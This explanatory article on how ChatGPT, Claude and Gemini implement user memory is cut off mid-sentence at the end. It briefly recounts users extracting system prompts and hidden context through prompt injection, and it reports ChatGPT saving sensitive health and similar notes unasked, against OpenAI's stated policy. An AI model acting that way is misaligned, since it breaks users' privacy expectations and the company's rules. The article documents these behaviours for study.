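# How memory is implemented in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other consumer assistants

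## What memory adds to a conversation with a chatbot

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that take in text and continue it. In these products, memory means that information about a user carries over from one conversation to later ones. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and Anthropic added a first version to Claude in August 2025. Google let Gemini use past chats for paying subscribers in 2025. It began extending the feature to free users everywhere except Europe in February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported.

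OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, shows two answers to a user who asks what to buy to get automatic flash control in "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to work out whether the camera, housing and flash are compatible. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two flash models, and recommends a specific trigger by part number. OpenAI picked the example, so it illustrates what the company wants from memory but doesn't show how often users get such answers.

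### Why a new conversation starts from nothing

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers set during training, and everyone who uses the same model uses the same weights. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who says that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same Claude model file, which never changes after that. Chatting does not alter the file, so telling the model something today does not by itself affect tomorrow's conversation.

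The model can use a fact about a particular person only if the fact is in the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. Context is usually measured in tokens, units of text that are each about three quarters of an English word.

Even a single conversation depends on the model being given what came before. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, tells them to send the full history with every request. In its examples, a greeting takes 12 input tokens and a question one exchange later takes 30, because the second request also includes the greeting and the reply. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes between messages.) Developers can also include earlier replies that Claude never wrote, and Claude continues from them because it has no other record of the conversation.

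A new chat does not include the messages from earlier chats. Its context starts with the system prompt, which is text supplied by the company, followed by the user's first message. A memory feature adds text about the user. Some of this text is there before the user types anything. More can be added during the conversation through a tool call, which is a request from the model, for example to search past chats. The company's software carries out the request and adds the result to the context.

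Here is a simplified, invented context for a user who mentioned being vegetarian a month ago, from top to bottom:

| Part of the context | Where it comes from | Example text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | The company | You are a helpful assistant. You can search the user's past chats. |
| Custom instructions | The user, in settings | Keep answers short. |
| Remembered text, already loaded | The memory system | The user is vegetarian. |
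| Current message | The user | Plan four dinners like the ones from last month. |
| Tool call | The model | Search past chats for "dinner recipes" |
| Tool result | The memory system | 9 November: liked the lentil curry, found the risotto too slow. |

Remembered text appears in the third and last rows. The user typed only the second and fourth rows, and may never see the third.

### Following one fact through a memory system

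Suppose a user writes "I am vegetarian" while asking for a recipe. Any memory design has to specify what to save from that remark, when to save it, where the saved information may be used, and when it enters the context.

An assistant can store a user's remark about food as a saved fact, a separate note that the model writes during a chat and the system keeps for later chats. It can instead fold the remark into a longer description of the user, where it may survive as half a sentence about cooking habits. It can also write nothing new and keep the old chat where a search can find it. By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health or religious belief, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, which gives a gluten allergy as an example of something a user would have to opt in to. Claude can presumably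 save a bare preference for vegetarian food, but it may save nothing if the user adds that the reason is religious.

The time before a new chat can draw on a remark varies from none to several days. ChatGPT's original saved facts and Claude's current memory are both written during the conversation, so the very next chat can use them. Background processes are slower. Claude's older summary, which a few organizations still use, refreshes every 24 hours. *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* (Shlok Khemani, 2026), a talk based on a year of reverse engineering these products, estimates that ChatGPT's background process runs every few days. If someone mentions at noon that they are vegetarian and opens a new chat about dinner at six, memory written during the conversation would help, but memory written by a background process may well not.

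A memory's scope is the set of conversations it can be written from and used in. The scope can be the whole account or a single project, which is a group of related chats with its own instructions. A vegetarian who develops menus for a steakhouse might well want the assistant to remember their diet in one project but not in another. Some chats can also use memories without writing them. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, explains that a temporary chat may use existing memories if the user allows it, but never creates or updates any.

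### Always-loaded and fetched memory

The last of the four decisions, when the fact enters the context, matters most for comparing designs. Always-loaded memory is user-specific text that the system places in the context of every conversation. Fetched memory enters the context only when the model or the system retrieves it for a particular request. If "The user is vegetarian" is always loaded, it is present whether the user wants a lasagne recipe or a spreadsheet formula, but if it is fetched, it is absent in both cases until something triggers a search.

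Consumer assistants use five designs, often in combination:

- Saved facts are short notes, and in ChatGPT's original version the whole list went into every conversation.
- Automatic use of past chats means that the system adds material from earlier conversations, such as a dated list of recent messages, without any request from the user.
- A background profile is a description of the user that a model writes and revises from past chats, outside any conversation, usually for loading into each new one.
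- Project memory confines what the assistant remembers to one group of chats, wholly or in part.
- Chat search leaves old conversations as they are and has the model fetch passages from them by tool call.

Project memory is defined by its scope, so its contents can be either always loaded or fetched when needed. Other kinds of memory tend to use one method or the other. Khemani describes the first version of Claude's memory as entirely fetched. Each conversation began with nothing about the user, and the model had one tool for searching past chats by topic and another for searching by date. Google took a similar approach when it connected Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced the feature in January, and Android Authority reported that Gemini picks out only the most relevant items when a request needs them.

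The two kinds of memory fail differently. Always-loaded text can turn up where the user doesn't want it, a problem called over-personalization. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume and getting a picture with a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. He had mentioned the town in earlier chats but not in the request. Fetched memory is more likely to be missing when it would have helped. If the vegetarian asks what to order for a team lunch, the model takes their diet into account only if it runs a search, which it may not do because the question doesn't refer to an earlier chat.

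People judging these products can ask which designs bring more information about the user into every conversation, and whether the assistant's behavior differs more from user to user as a result. Memory load is the number of tokens of remembered user-specific text in the context of one conversation. Behavioral divergence is roughly how far the answers two users get to the same message differ beyond chance variation. A higher memory load does not necessarily lead to more divergence. A thousand tokens about someone's programming habits may have no effect on the recipes an assistant suggests, though four words about being vegetarian can change every one of them.

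### Custom instructions, long chats and training

Custom instructions are text that the user writes in the settings for the assistant to follow in every chat. They predate memory. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends them for stable preferences such as role, tone and format. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* sets the limit at 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the higher plans. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* calls Claude's equivalent "Instructions for Claude", and Gemini has "Instructions for Gemini".

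User-written instructions technically resemble always-loaded memory, since the same text accompanies every conversation, but the user wrote every word and knows what is there. This distinction is less clear in Google's version, where the user can either type information into a settings page or ask to save it in a chat, and both methods add to the same list. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of information to save.

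Custom instructions also provide early evidence that companies knew always-loaded text could intrude. On the day the feature launched, a developer known as swyx got ChatGPT to reveal the wording OpenAI had put around the user's instructions. *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* (Willison, 2023) quotes this wording, in which OpenAI told the model that the user's profile was "not relevant to 99% of requests" and that it should consider the relevance before answering. So from the start, how much text to load and how much it should influence the answer were separate design problems.

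A long single conversation needs no memory feature while its earlier messages are still in the context. Once the conversation outgrows the model's limit, details from the beginning drop out. Users also start new chats to get rid of a line of discussion that has gone wrong, and memory makes that reset less complete. When Willison tested whether a ChatGPT model could guess where a photo had been taken, the model had access to the location from previous chats, so he had to run the experiment again.

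People also confuse memory with training on user chats. Training produces new weights that are used for everyone, and months can pass between one model and the next. Memory changes the context of one user's next conversation without changing the weights. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. This setting is separate from the memory switch.

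### How outsiders know what a closed product does

None of these companies publishes the full context that its assistant receives. Outsiders learn about it from company documentation, the products' settings pages, tool calls that appear on screen, and text the model repeats when asked.

Documentation is the best authority on what the controls do, such as whether deleting a chat also deletes a memory made from it. It is much vaguer about the text that memory adds to a conversation. OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but it doesn't give the length of the remembered text or specify what loads automatically. Help pages also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* described each Claude project as having its own separate memory. By late November, the same page said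 that a project also drew on the user's general memory unless the user turned that off, so a claim about project memory in Claude is of little use without a date.

What users can read about themselves on a settings page may not be what the model reads. Anthropic says that Claude's settings list everything it remembers, topic by topic. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary is a high-level view that may omit details, and Khemani calls it a model-written summary of a profile that was already a model-written summary. The labels under individual answers can also be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI warns that its "Sources" may not show every factor behind a response, and Google warns that its "Your saved info" label sometimes appears by mistake. In a remark about Bing that Willison quotes, Mikhail Parakhin recalled that the team planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles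 after people objected to lines like "Has narcissistic tendencies".

A visible tool call is stronger evidence than a general description because it records an event in the conversation. When Claude searches old chats, the search appears on screen. Willison also asked Claude to list its tools in September 2025, and the two it named for past chats matched Khemani's findings. But a tool call shows only what the model fetched, so a conversation without one may still contain a page of text that is always loaded.

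The remaining method is to ask the model to print its own context. Most of the public knowledge about always-loaded memory comes from this method, but it needs the most care because a model can make things up about itself. In March 2023 Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, told a user that its training data included Gmail. Willison (2023) recounts the episode and Google's firm denials in *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*. The same doubt applies to any assistant's answer when a user asks whether it drew on past chats.

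Printed context is easier to trust when it contains details a user can check. In May 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT to repeat everything under four specific headings, word for word. The output included the age of the account in weeks, the phone app's version number and the share of past conversations held with each model. It also placed the user in Half Moon Bay, which fits the sign in the dog picture. Agreement between investigators is another reason for trust. Willison first guessed that ChatGPT was searching old chats, but changed his mind after the security researcher Johann Rehberger found signs of a detailed summary inserted at the start of each new chat.

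*How ChatGPT Memory Works* (2025) describes an attempt to recover ChatGPT's own replies from earlier conversations. The replies it produced were plausible but much less accurate than its reproductions of the user's messages. Either the system stored replies in a condensed form or the model was inventing them. Later that year, Khemani reported that the recent-chat section of the context held only the user's messages, so invention is the likelier explanation, at least for that section.

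## Facts saved during a chat

OpenAI started testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024 and opened it to Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea on 29 April, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The company gave the model a new tool called "bio" for writing notes about the user.

### How ChatGPT writes a note

Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, described the tool one day after the test began, using a system prompt he had got ChatGPT to print. According to the prompt, the model saves information by addressing a message to "bio", and that information then appears in the "model set context" of future conversations. A model can invent such text, but the description fits the chat records that Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected from ChatGPT users for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, where the bio tool's replies contain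 the phrase "model set context updated".

For a user who asks for dinner ideas and adds "remember that I'm vegetarian", the process runs like this:

1. The model reads the message and writes a short text to the bio tool, such as "User is vegetarian."
2. The software stores that text as a separate note and returns a confirmation to the model.
3. The user sees that ChatGPT has saved a memory, and the model answers the question about dinner.
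4. When the user opens another chat, the system places the list of notes in the context before the first message.

Users can sort the list by newest or oldest, so the software must also record when it saved each note. The model can use the same tool to change or remove a note.

Only the note carries over to later conversations, and the model chooses its wording even when the user asked for it to be saved. If the user was talking about a vegetarian dinner guest and the model saved "User is vegetarian", the note won't show the mistake in the next conversation.

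The list had limited space, and users could get a "memory full" message. In October 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT manage the list for Plus and Pro users on the web. ChatGPT keeps some notes "top of mind" and moves others to the background, depending on how recent a detail is and how often the user talks about the topic. Presumably the background notes no longer enter every conversation, though OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly. An allergy that someone mentioned once, two years ago, would rank low by both measures, and the user would have to remember to raise its priority by hand.

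### What a user can see and delete

The saved list is unusually easy to inspect. The settings page shows each note separately, and users can delete notes there or tell ChatGPT in a chat to forget something. Since October 2025, some users have also been able to search the list and restore earlier versions of it.

ChatGPT stores a saved note separately from the chat it came from, so deleting one does not delete the other. If someone tells ChatGPT about a divorce and then deletes the chat, ChatGPT may still have a note about it. If they delete the note instead, the divorce can come up again if ChatGPT also draws on past chats. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* tells users to delete both to remove something fully. Switching saved memories off does not delete anything. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

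### Why notes go stale

The original design had no step for rechecking notes, so a note that was accurate when the model wrote it could become outdated. The model wrote notes only during a conversation and, according to OpenAI, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. If a user came home from a trip and asked about something else, the model got no such cue, and the note about the trip remained.

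Saved facts can become outdated. Khemani's list had an entry about an upcoming trip to Bengaluru, and it was still being added to his context when he gave his 2026 talk in San Francisco. OpenAI gives the example of a user who mentioned being in Singapore, then returned home to California and asked for takeout that was still open. ChatGPT recommended 24-hour restaurants in Singapore. Notes with relative dates become outdated even faster. For example, "The user is planning their birthday party for next Saturday" is wrong within about a week.

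New notes don't necessarily replace old ones. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works* quotes OpenAI as saying that saved memories could contradict one another and that users had to manage updates themselves.

OpenAI has tested how well ChatGPT answers questions whose correct answers change over time. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* gives the 2024 saved list a score of 9.4%, but this small website is the only source for that figure. By 2025, ChatGPT had also begun to use material from past chats. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, which reports scores from that year on, gives the 2025 system 52.2%. If both figures are right, the saved list alone was nearly useless for such questions.

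### A study of 2,050 notes

Dash and colleagues provide rare evidence of what the bio tool wrote for real users. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants obtained their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them. Everyone had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, 58 were men, and nearly all came from Europe or the United States. These are fairly heavy users, so the typical account probably has fewer notes.

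The researchers found 2,050 entries from 65 of the participants, about 32 each, and none from the other 15. In conversations that produced any entries, about one user message in eleven led to one. The count covers every successful write to the bio tool, which can include changes to older entries, so it may not match the list a participant saw in settings.

The study's main finding is that the system created 96% of the entries without a request. The researchers searched the user's message for expressions such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", and found them in only 84 cases. This probably undercounts requests somewhat, because the expressions they list are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even with three times as many requests, the system would have created almost nine in ten entries without one.

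The researchers also report that 28% of entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the entries, and two of the researchers checked its labels on 100 of them. The two agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74%, so the 28% is approximate. About 7% of entries fell into the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and ethnicity, and 35% of participants had at least one entry about their health.

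OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information on its own initiative. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were labeled sensitive, but the study counted only 84 requests to save anything. Even if all 84 had concerned sensitive information, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive entries without being asked. The weak labeling makes the exact number doubtful, but it is hard to attribute the whole gap to labeling errors.

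The 52% of entries found to contain psychological information include mundane ones, because the researchers defined the term broadly. They used seven categories of mental state, and 73% of the psychological entries were in "desires", which covers preferences and goals as well as deep wishes. Another category, knowledge, includes a note that the user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. Some of these are intimate, such as a note that the user has felt lonely despite having friends and family. Agreement between GPT-4o and the researchers was much better for psychological information, at 93%.

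The researchers also reported that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what users wrote. They measured this by how many of a note's words also occur somewhere in the user's history, including earlier notes, so a false note made of words from that history would still score well. The figure drops to 47% when the comparison covers only the message that triggered the note.

In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings are misleading because the notes came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. In other cases, ChatGPT did infer too much. For example, when one participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

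An accurate note can still be useless. The paper's example of a directly stated note is that the user "has reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model". This probably won't be useful in another conversation.

Users can influence what ChatGPT saves by how they phrase a question. Dash and colleagues trained open models to rewrite messages so that they reveal less about the sender. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting. On 36 test messages, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewrites to be less personal than the originals, and the researchers found that the answers were usually just as useful. They didn't test whether ChatGPT would save fewer notes.

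### Gemini's saved info

Users can add to Gemini's saved info by typing in the settings or by asking Gemini in a chat to save something. Google's help page mentions no way for Gemini to add to this list unasked. Users can edit or delete each note and switch the whole list off. Users under 18 can't use the feature, and Gemini won't save information that appears to break Google's terms of service.

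By late 2026 the list may have become harder to find. On 26 October, Oberoi (2026) wrote in *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* that the easiest way to check what Gemini has saved on request was to ask Gemini. That doesn't fit well with the settings list on the help page, which may describe an older layout. Asking Gemini is a weak check, since its answer may be made up. Oberoi found an unfinished "Remembered items" page in the Google app's code, where users could view and manage saved text and images. It would sit next to a separate setting for what Gemini learns from past chats. Google may never release the page.

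### Claude's topics

Claude's current memory also saves information during the conversation, but organizes it into topics. Anthropic introduced this system in 2026, replacing the older daily summary. Claude saves information without being asked, and users can also tell it to remember something. Memory is on by default for individual accounts, including free ones.

A topic in Claude's memory is larger than a single ChatGPT note. The user can read, edit or delete it in the settings, and one correction applies to all later conversations. Grouping should make contradictions easier to spot, since two statements about the same project are more likely to end up side by side. A topic can still go out of date, for example if a deadline moves and the user doesn't tell Claude.

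In Claude, as in ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it, even when an organization's retention period deletes the chat automatically. Some organizations' retention periods also apply to the memories themselves, in which case Claude's system deletes an entry that has gone too long without an update, whether or not it is still true.

The biggest difference from ChatGPT's original list is in how Claude handles sensitive subjects. Anthropic divides information into three groups:

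| Type of information | What Claude does |
| --- | --- |
| Everyday context, such as work, projects and preferences | Saves it by default |
| Sensitive topics, such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity | Saves it only if the user has opted in |
| Government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status | Never saves it, even on request |

The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user opt in. After that, a notice appears each time it saves something sensitive. Older versions of the mobile app can't display the notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive topics there. Opting in has no effect on earlier remarks, and opting out removes the sensitive items already in memory.

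These rules are stricter and more visible than an instruction to the model to avoid sensitive notes. But Claude still has to recognize that a remark is sensitive, which is where ChatGPT seems to have failed. Anthropic says it evaluates memory for safety, but its help page gives no error rate to compare with ChatGPT's 7%.

Anthropic has not said publicly whether Claude reads all of a user's topics in every chat or only a selection. It said that the old daily summary provided context for every new conversation outside a project, but as of late November 2026 its description of topics has no equivalent statement. Its promise that a correction applies to every conversation from then on would be true whether Claude read every topic, read a selection, or loaded a list of titles and opened the ones it needed. The difference hardly matters for a user with three topics, but for someone with a hundred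 it determines whether Claude also reads pages about their job when they ask about a recipe.

### Notes on request and notes the model decides to write

Gemini adds facts to its list when the user asks, while ChatGPT saved most of its notes without being asked. Claude does both. This difference affects how much work the user has to do and which mistakes the user is likely to notice.

| | The user asks for the note | The model decides to write it |
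| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort | The user has to think of it in advance | No effort to create, but someone has to check it |
| Coverage | Small: 84 of 2,050 entries in the ChatGPT study | Much wider, including trivia |
| Typical error | A useful fact is missing | A guess, or a remark about someone else, becomes a fact about the user |
| How the error shows | The user has to repeat something | The answer rests on a false assumption, often without mentioning it |

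Users rarely ask a chatbot to remember something because they open it to get something done, and few stop to consider what a future conversation might need. Only 25 participants in the study of ChatGPT asked for a memory update. But a missing note is easy to notice. A vegetarian who gets a recipe for beef stew knows at once what went wrong and can fix it in one sentence.

A mistaken note is hard to catch. If ChatGPT has wrongly saved that someone likes Nirvana, their music recommendations may lean toward grunge for months, and each one will look reasonable. To find the cause, the user would have to open the settings and read the list of saved notes. Khemani argues that the work of maintaining notes never really went away, because users who saw ChatGPT create them felt responsible for them. Notes can go stale whether the user asked for them or ChatGPT saved them on its own, although a user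 who asked for a note is presumably more likely to remember it.

Requested notes also suit people who care about exact wording. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, the user Deltarune objected that an automatic summary can't preserve precise details and exceptions. Another user in the thread had saved notes with rules for when ChatGPT should ask clarifying questions and for patching drafts instead of rewriting them. A summary that reduced these rules to "prefers careful editing" would lose most of their value. The thread doesn't show how many people use saved notes this way.

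None of this shows which method gives better answers. Dash and colleagues studied how ChatGPT wrote notes but didn't measure how the notes affected later conversations.

### Whether ChatGPT's saved list is still in use

It is for at least some accounts, as of late October 2026, but it is no longer the standard system where OpenAI has released its newer memory.

On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began moving Plus and Pro users in the United States to a memory system that a background process keeps up to date, a method the company calls "dreaming". The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT recalled facts about the user correctly 41.5% of the time with the 2024 saved list and 82.8% with the new system. OpenAI's release notes for the change include instructions for switching back to the "legacy saved memories system" in the settings.

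About a month later, Khemani said in his talk that this update had deprecated the fact list. That is right in the sense that OpenAI has superseded the list, but the list still exists. In late October, OpenAI's help page still described the saved list as the legacy option and explained how to switch to it on accounts that offer the choice. On the forum, a reply signed "Mark G." said the new summary was "not intended to replace Saved Memories", which is hard to reconcile with the word "legacy". OpenAI hasn't said how many people still use the list or how long it will remain.

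In another forum thread from 2026, *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, several users report that after switching back to the saved list, they no longer have a separate switch for turning off past chats. One of them found that ChatGPT kept bringing in theories from an unrelated conversation, although these were in neither the saved notes nor the project files. OpenAI's help page still describes the switch, but only for accounts whose settings include it. For users without it, ChatGPT can still draw on other chats that the saved list doesn't show, even when the list is short and correct.

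## User profiles written in the background

Apart from the saved list, most of what ChatGPT carries over from other chats comes from a profile of the user that it writes in the background. Gemini has one too, and Claude had one until 2026. For more than a year, ChatGPT users had no page where they could read theirs.

Khemani describes the process as a loop:

1. The system holds a profile of the user, which may be nearly empty at first.
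2. It places the profile in the context of each new chat, where it influences the answers.
3. The user mentions new things in those chats.
4. Some time later, a model goes through the chats and works what it finds into the profile.
5. The revised profile goes into the next chats, and so on.

Khemani calls this a form of continual learning that happens outside the weights.

A profile can also influence the conversations that its next version draws on. Suppose someone asks for vegetarian recipes three times in one week because vegetarian friends are staying with them, and the profile then describes them as a vegetarian cook. When they ask for restaurants a month later, ChatGPT suggests vegetarian ones, and they pick one and ask for directions. The next rewrite of the profile then has a fourth conversation about vegetarian food to draw on. It's unclear how often this happens. Quartz (2026) raises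 a similar concern about flattery, arguing that one agreeable answer can shape answers weeks later, even on other topics. Whether this can happen through the profile depends on whether the model that writes it reads the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. Outside investigators have seen only the resulting profile, not what the model reads to write it.

### What investigators found in ChatGPT's profile

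On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could use all of a user's past conversations, through a setting called "Reference chat history". Plus and Pro subscribers got it first. In June 2025, free users began to get a lighter version that covered only recent conversations. OpenAI later described the April release as the first version of "dreaming", its background process for memory.

The most detailed early description is Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), a blog post by Johann Rehberger, the security researcher whose findings changed Willison's mind. He got ChatGPT to print its context on two accounts in the weeks after the launch. Besides the saved facts, he found five parts:

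| Part | What it held | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response preferences | 15 entries on how the user likes to be answered | Often asks for structured formats such as XML or JSON |
| Topic highlights | 8 entries on subjects of past chats, with rough dates | Scripts for security monitoring, late 2023 through 2024 |
| User insights | 14 entries about the person | Speaks at cybersecurity conferences |
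| Recent conversations | About 40 chats, each with a time, a short title and the user's messages | A question about the weather in Seattle, then one about Portland |
| Usage metadata | 17 entries in the web version | Pro plan, dark mode, active on 6 of the last 7 days |

Only the preferences, highlights and insights are a profile in the strict sense. The recent conversations are closer to a log, and software generates the metadata from account activity.

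The log left out ChatGPT's replies. Rehberger suspected that including them would take up too much space and make it easier for errors and malicious instructions to spread from one chat to the next. The log gave exact start times for the five newest chats but only the hour for older ones.

Some details look like leftovers from an internal system. Every profile entry Rehberger saw was labeled "high" confidence, so the labels didn't distinguish reliable entries from doubtful ones. The metadata Willison printed included a tally of his last 121 messages, with 30 marked as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad. OpenAI apparently had a classifier scoring the conversations, and the scores ended up in the text ChatGPT reads before answering.

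Rehberger had expected ChatGPT to search past conversations. He asked three times about specific, one-off conversations from about a year earlier, and ChatGPT had no information about any of them. Three attempts is a small test, but the result fits his other findings. It also helps explain OpenAI's statement that chat history has no storage limit, since a profile can draw on any number of old chats if each one leaves behind only a phrase, or nothing.

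His printouts contained errors. ChatGPT sometimes copied entries from other parts into the list of saved facts, and one overview mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. But on an account he had barely used, the insights section contained only "Nothing yet." If the model had been inventing the whole profile, it would probably have invented something there too.

In all four user insights that Willison quotes from his May 2025 printout, the subject is listed as coming up between June and October 2024, but his topic highlights run to April 2025. The system may have rewritten the two parts on different schedules, in which case the insights were about seven months old. Or the model that wrote the profile may have got the dates wrong.

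In 2026, Khemani described a larger and differently organized profile. It had 16 sections, including one on his personal life and one on what he was working on, and came to almost 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words. He estimates that ChatGPT updates it every few days. The entries are dense strings of keywords, which he compares to clues that the model connects to the current conversation. Khemani dates this profile to April 2025, but his sections don't match the headings that Rehberger and Willison found that spring, so OpenAI presumably reorganized it later. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the length or the update schedule, which are based on one person's observations of one account.

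### The June 2026 rebuild

Until June 2026, the profile supplemented the saved list. OpenAI says it was never good enough to serve as the whole memory system, but the new version, Dreaming V3, is meant to be. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that free users would get it within weeks.

The main change is that the system revises entries as time passes. If a user mentions a trip, the profile may at first contain "You're going to Singapore in July". After July, the system changes this to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to recommending restaurants near the user's home.

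OpenAI evaluates memory on three abilities. The first is carrying facts forward, as in the underwater photography example. The second is following preferences and constraints, such as by suggesting meatless meals to a vegetarian. The third is staying current as time passes.

According to The Decoder, the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the saved list to 67.9% with the 2025 combination of saved list and profile, and then to 82.8% with the new system. The score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. Some of these gains could come from better underlying models rather than better memory. The new system still gets about one in four time-dependent questions wrong, and more than one in four questions about preferences.

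The tests, as OpenAI describes them, mostly use questions where memory should help. The preferences category includes instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again", but OpenAI doesn't mention testing whether the system brings up remembered details when the user doesn't want them. A system could do well on all three measures and still make unwanted additions, such as putting the user's home town in pictures.

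OpenAI also cut the computation needed to run dreaming for free users to about a fifth of what it had been. It says this made the wider release practical and let it give Plus and Pro users more memory capacity.

The rebuild added a settings page called the memory summary, sorted under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. According to Khemani, this page summarizes the profile rather than showing its actual text. That would explain why The Decoder, writing about the page, describes coherent prose, while Khemani, writing about the profile itself, describes packed keywords. OpenAI says the summary can leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", but gives no examples of unsuitable details.

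Users can type corrections into the summary or highlight a passage to correct it. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the original chat in place. A stronger option deletes the remembered information in the summary and turns memory off. It doesn't delete the chats, so ChatGPT may relearn the same things from them if the user turns memory back on.

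### Claude's daily summary

Claude began writing user profiles for some customers on 11 September 2025. Earlier that day, Khemani had published an article arguing that Claude's memory, which then relied entirely on searches, was the opposite of ChatGPT's. He was right about the version he had studied, but within hours his description was out of date for those customers.

Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* introduced the profile as a "memory summary" for companies on the Team and Enterprise plans. Max subscribers got it in October, and Pro subscribers were due to get it within days, as an option they had to turn on, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025). Free users got memory in March 2026, according to Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, a guide for Syracuse University. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced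 the summary with topics that Claude saves during the chat, so most free users had the summary for about five months.

Every 24 hours, a model reviewed the user's chats and revised the summary, which was then added to each new conversation outside a project. Khemani says it was in full sentences and about 1,000 tokens long, a quarter the length of his ChatGPT profile. Users could read the summary in the settings. If they asked for a change, Claude rewrote it at once, without waiting for the daily update. They could also see a list of their earlier requests and remove any that no longer applied.

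In the old system, deleting a conversation also removed its contribution to the summary within a day, according to Anthropic's help page. For people who moved to topics, memory is now up to date by the next chat, but they can no longer remove a remark from Claude's memory just by deleting the conversation.

### Gemini's dated entries and Memory summary

Google made Gemini's use of past chats automatic in August 2025. Before that, subscribers had to ask Gemini to recall an earlier conversation. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* reported that the setting was on by default and came first to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model in selected countries. It was also on by default when it later reached Britain, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

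Much less is known about the text of Gemini's profile than about ChatGPT's. Khemani reports that each memory has a log of when Gemini created it and when it last changed. These dates should help identify stale entries. For example, if "planning a move to Berlin" is dated fourteen months ago, the plan may be out of date, and Gemini could check with the user.

For over a year, users had no good way to read this profile. In November 2026 Google released a page called Memory summary. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the page groups details under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and lets users edit them or look through a history of changes. Officially it is for adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan and use Gemini in English, but Keverenge found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country.

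Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tried the page a day later. Gemini generated the summary from her chats and connected Google apps when she opened it. She had told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, and the summary included this in English. After she typed an instruction to remove it, Gemini could no longer say how many cats she had, but it remembered that she had changed something about cats in her Gemini memory.

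This is harmless when the deleted information is about cats, but someone who deletes a mention of a pregnancy or a job search might not want the assistant to retain evidence that something was deleted. Because Gemini writes the summary on request, users also can't be sure it matches what the model receives in a chat.

| | ChatGPT's profile | Claude's daily summary | Gemini's profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
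| In use | Since April 2025, rebuilt June 2026 | September 2025 to August 2026 for most users | Since August 2025 |
| Length | Almost 4,000 tokens in one account | About 1,000 tokens | Unknown |
| Updates | Every few days | Every 24 hours | Unknown |
| Form | Dense keywords | Full sentences | Entries with dates |
| What users can read | A summary of it, since June 2026 | The text itself | A summary written on request, since November 2026 |

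### Long profiles and frequent updates

Khemani explains the difference between ChatGPT and Claude by cost. A company pays to update a profile and then pays again each time a model reads it, so for one user over one month:

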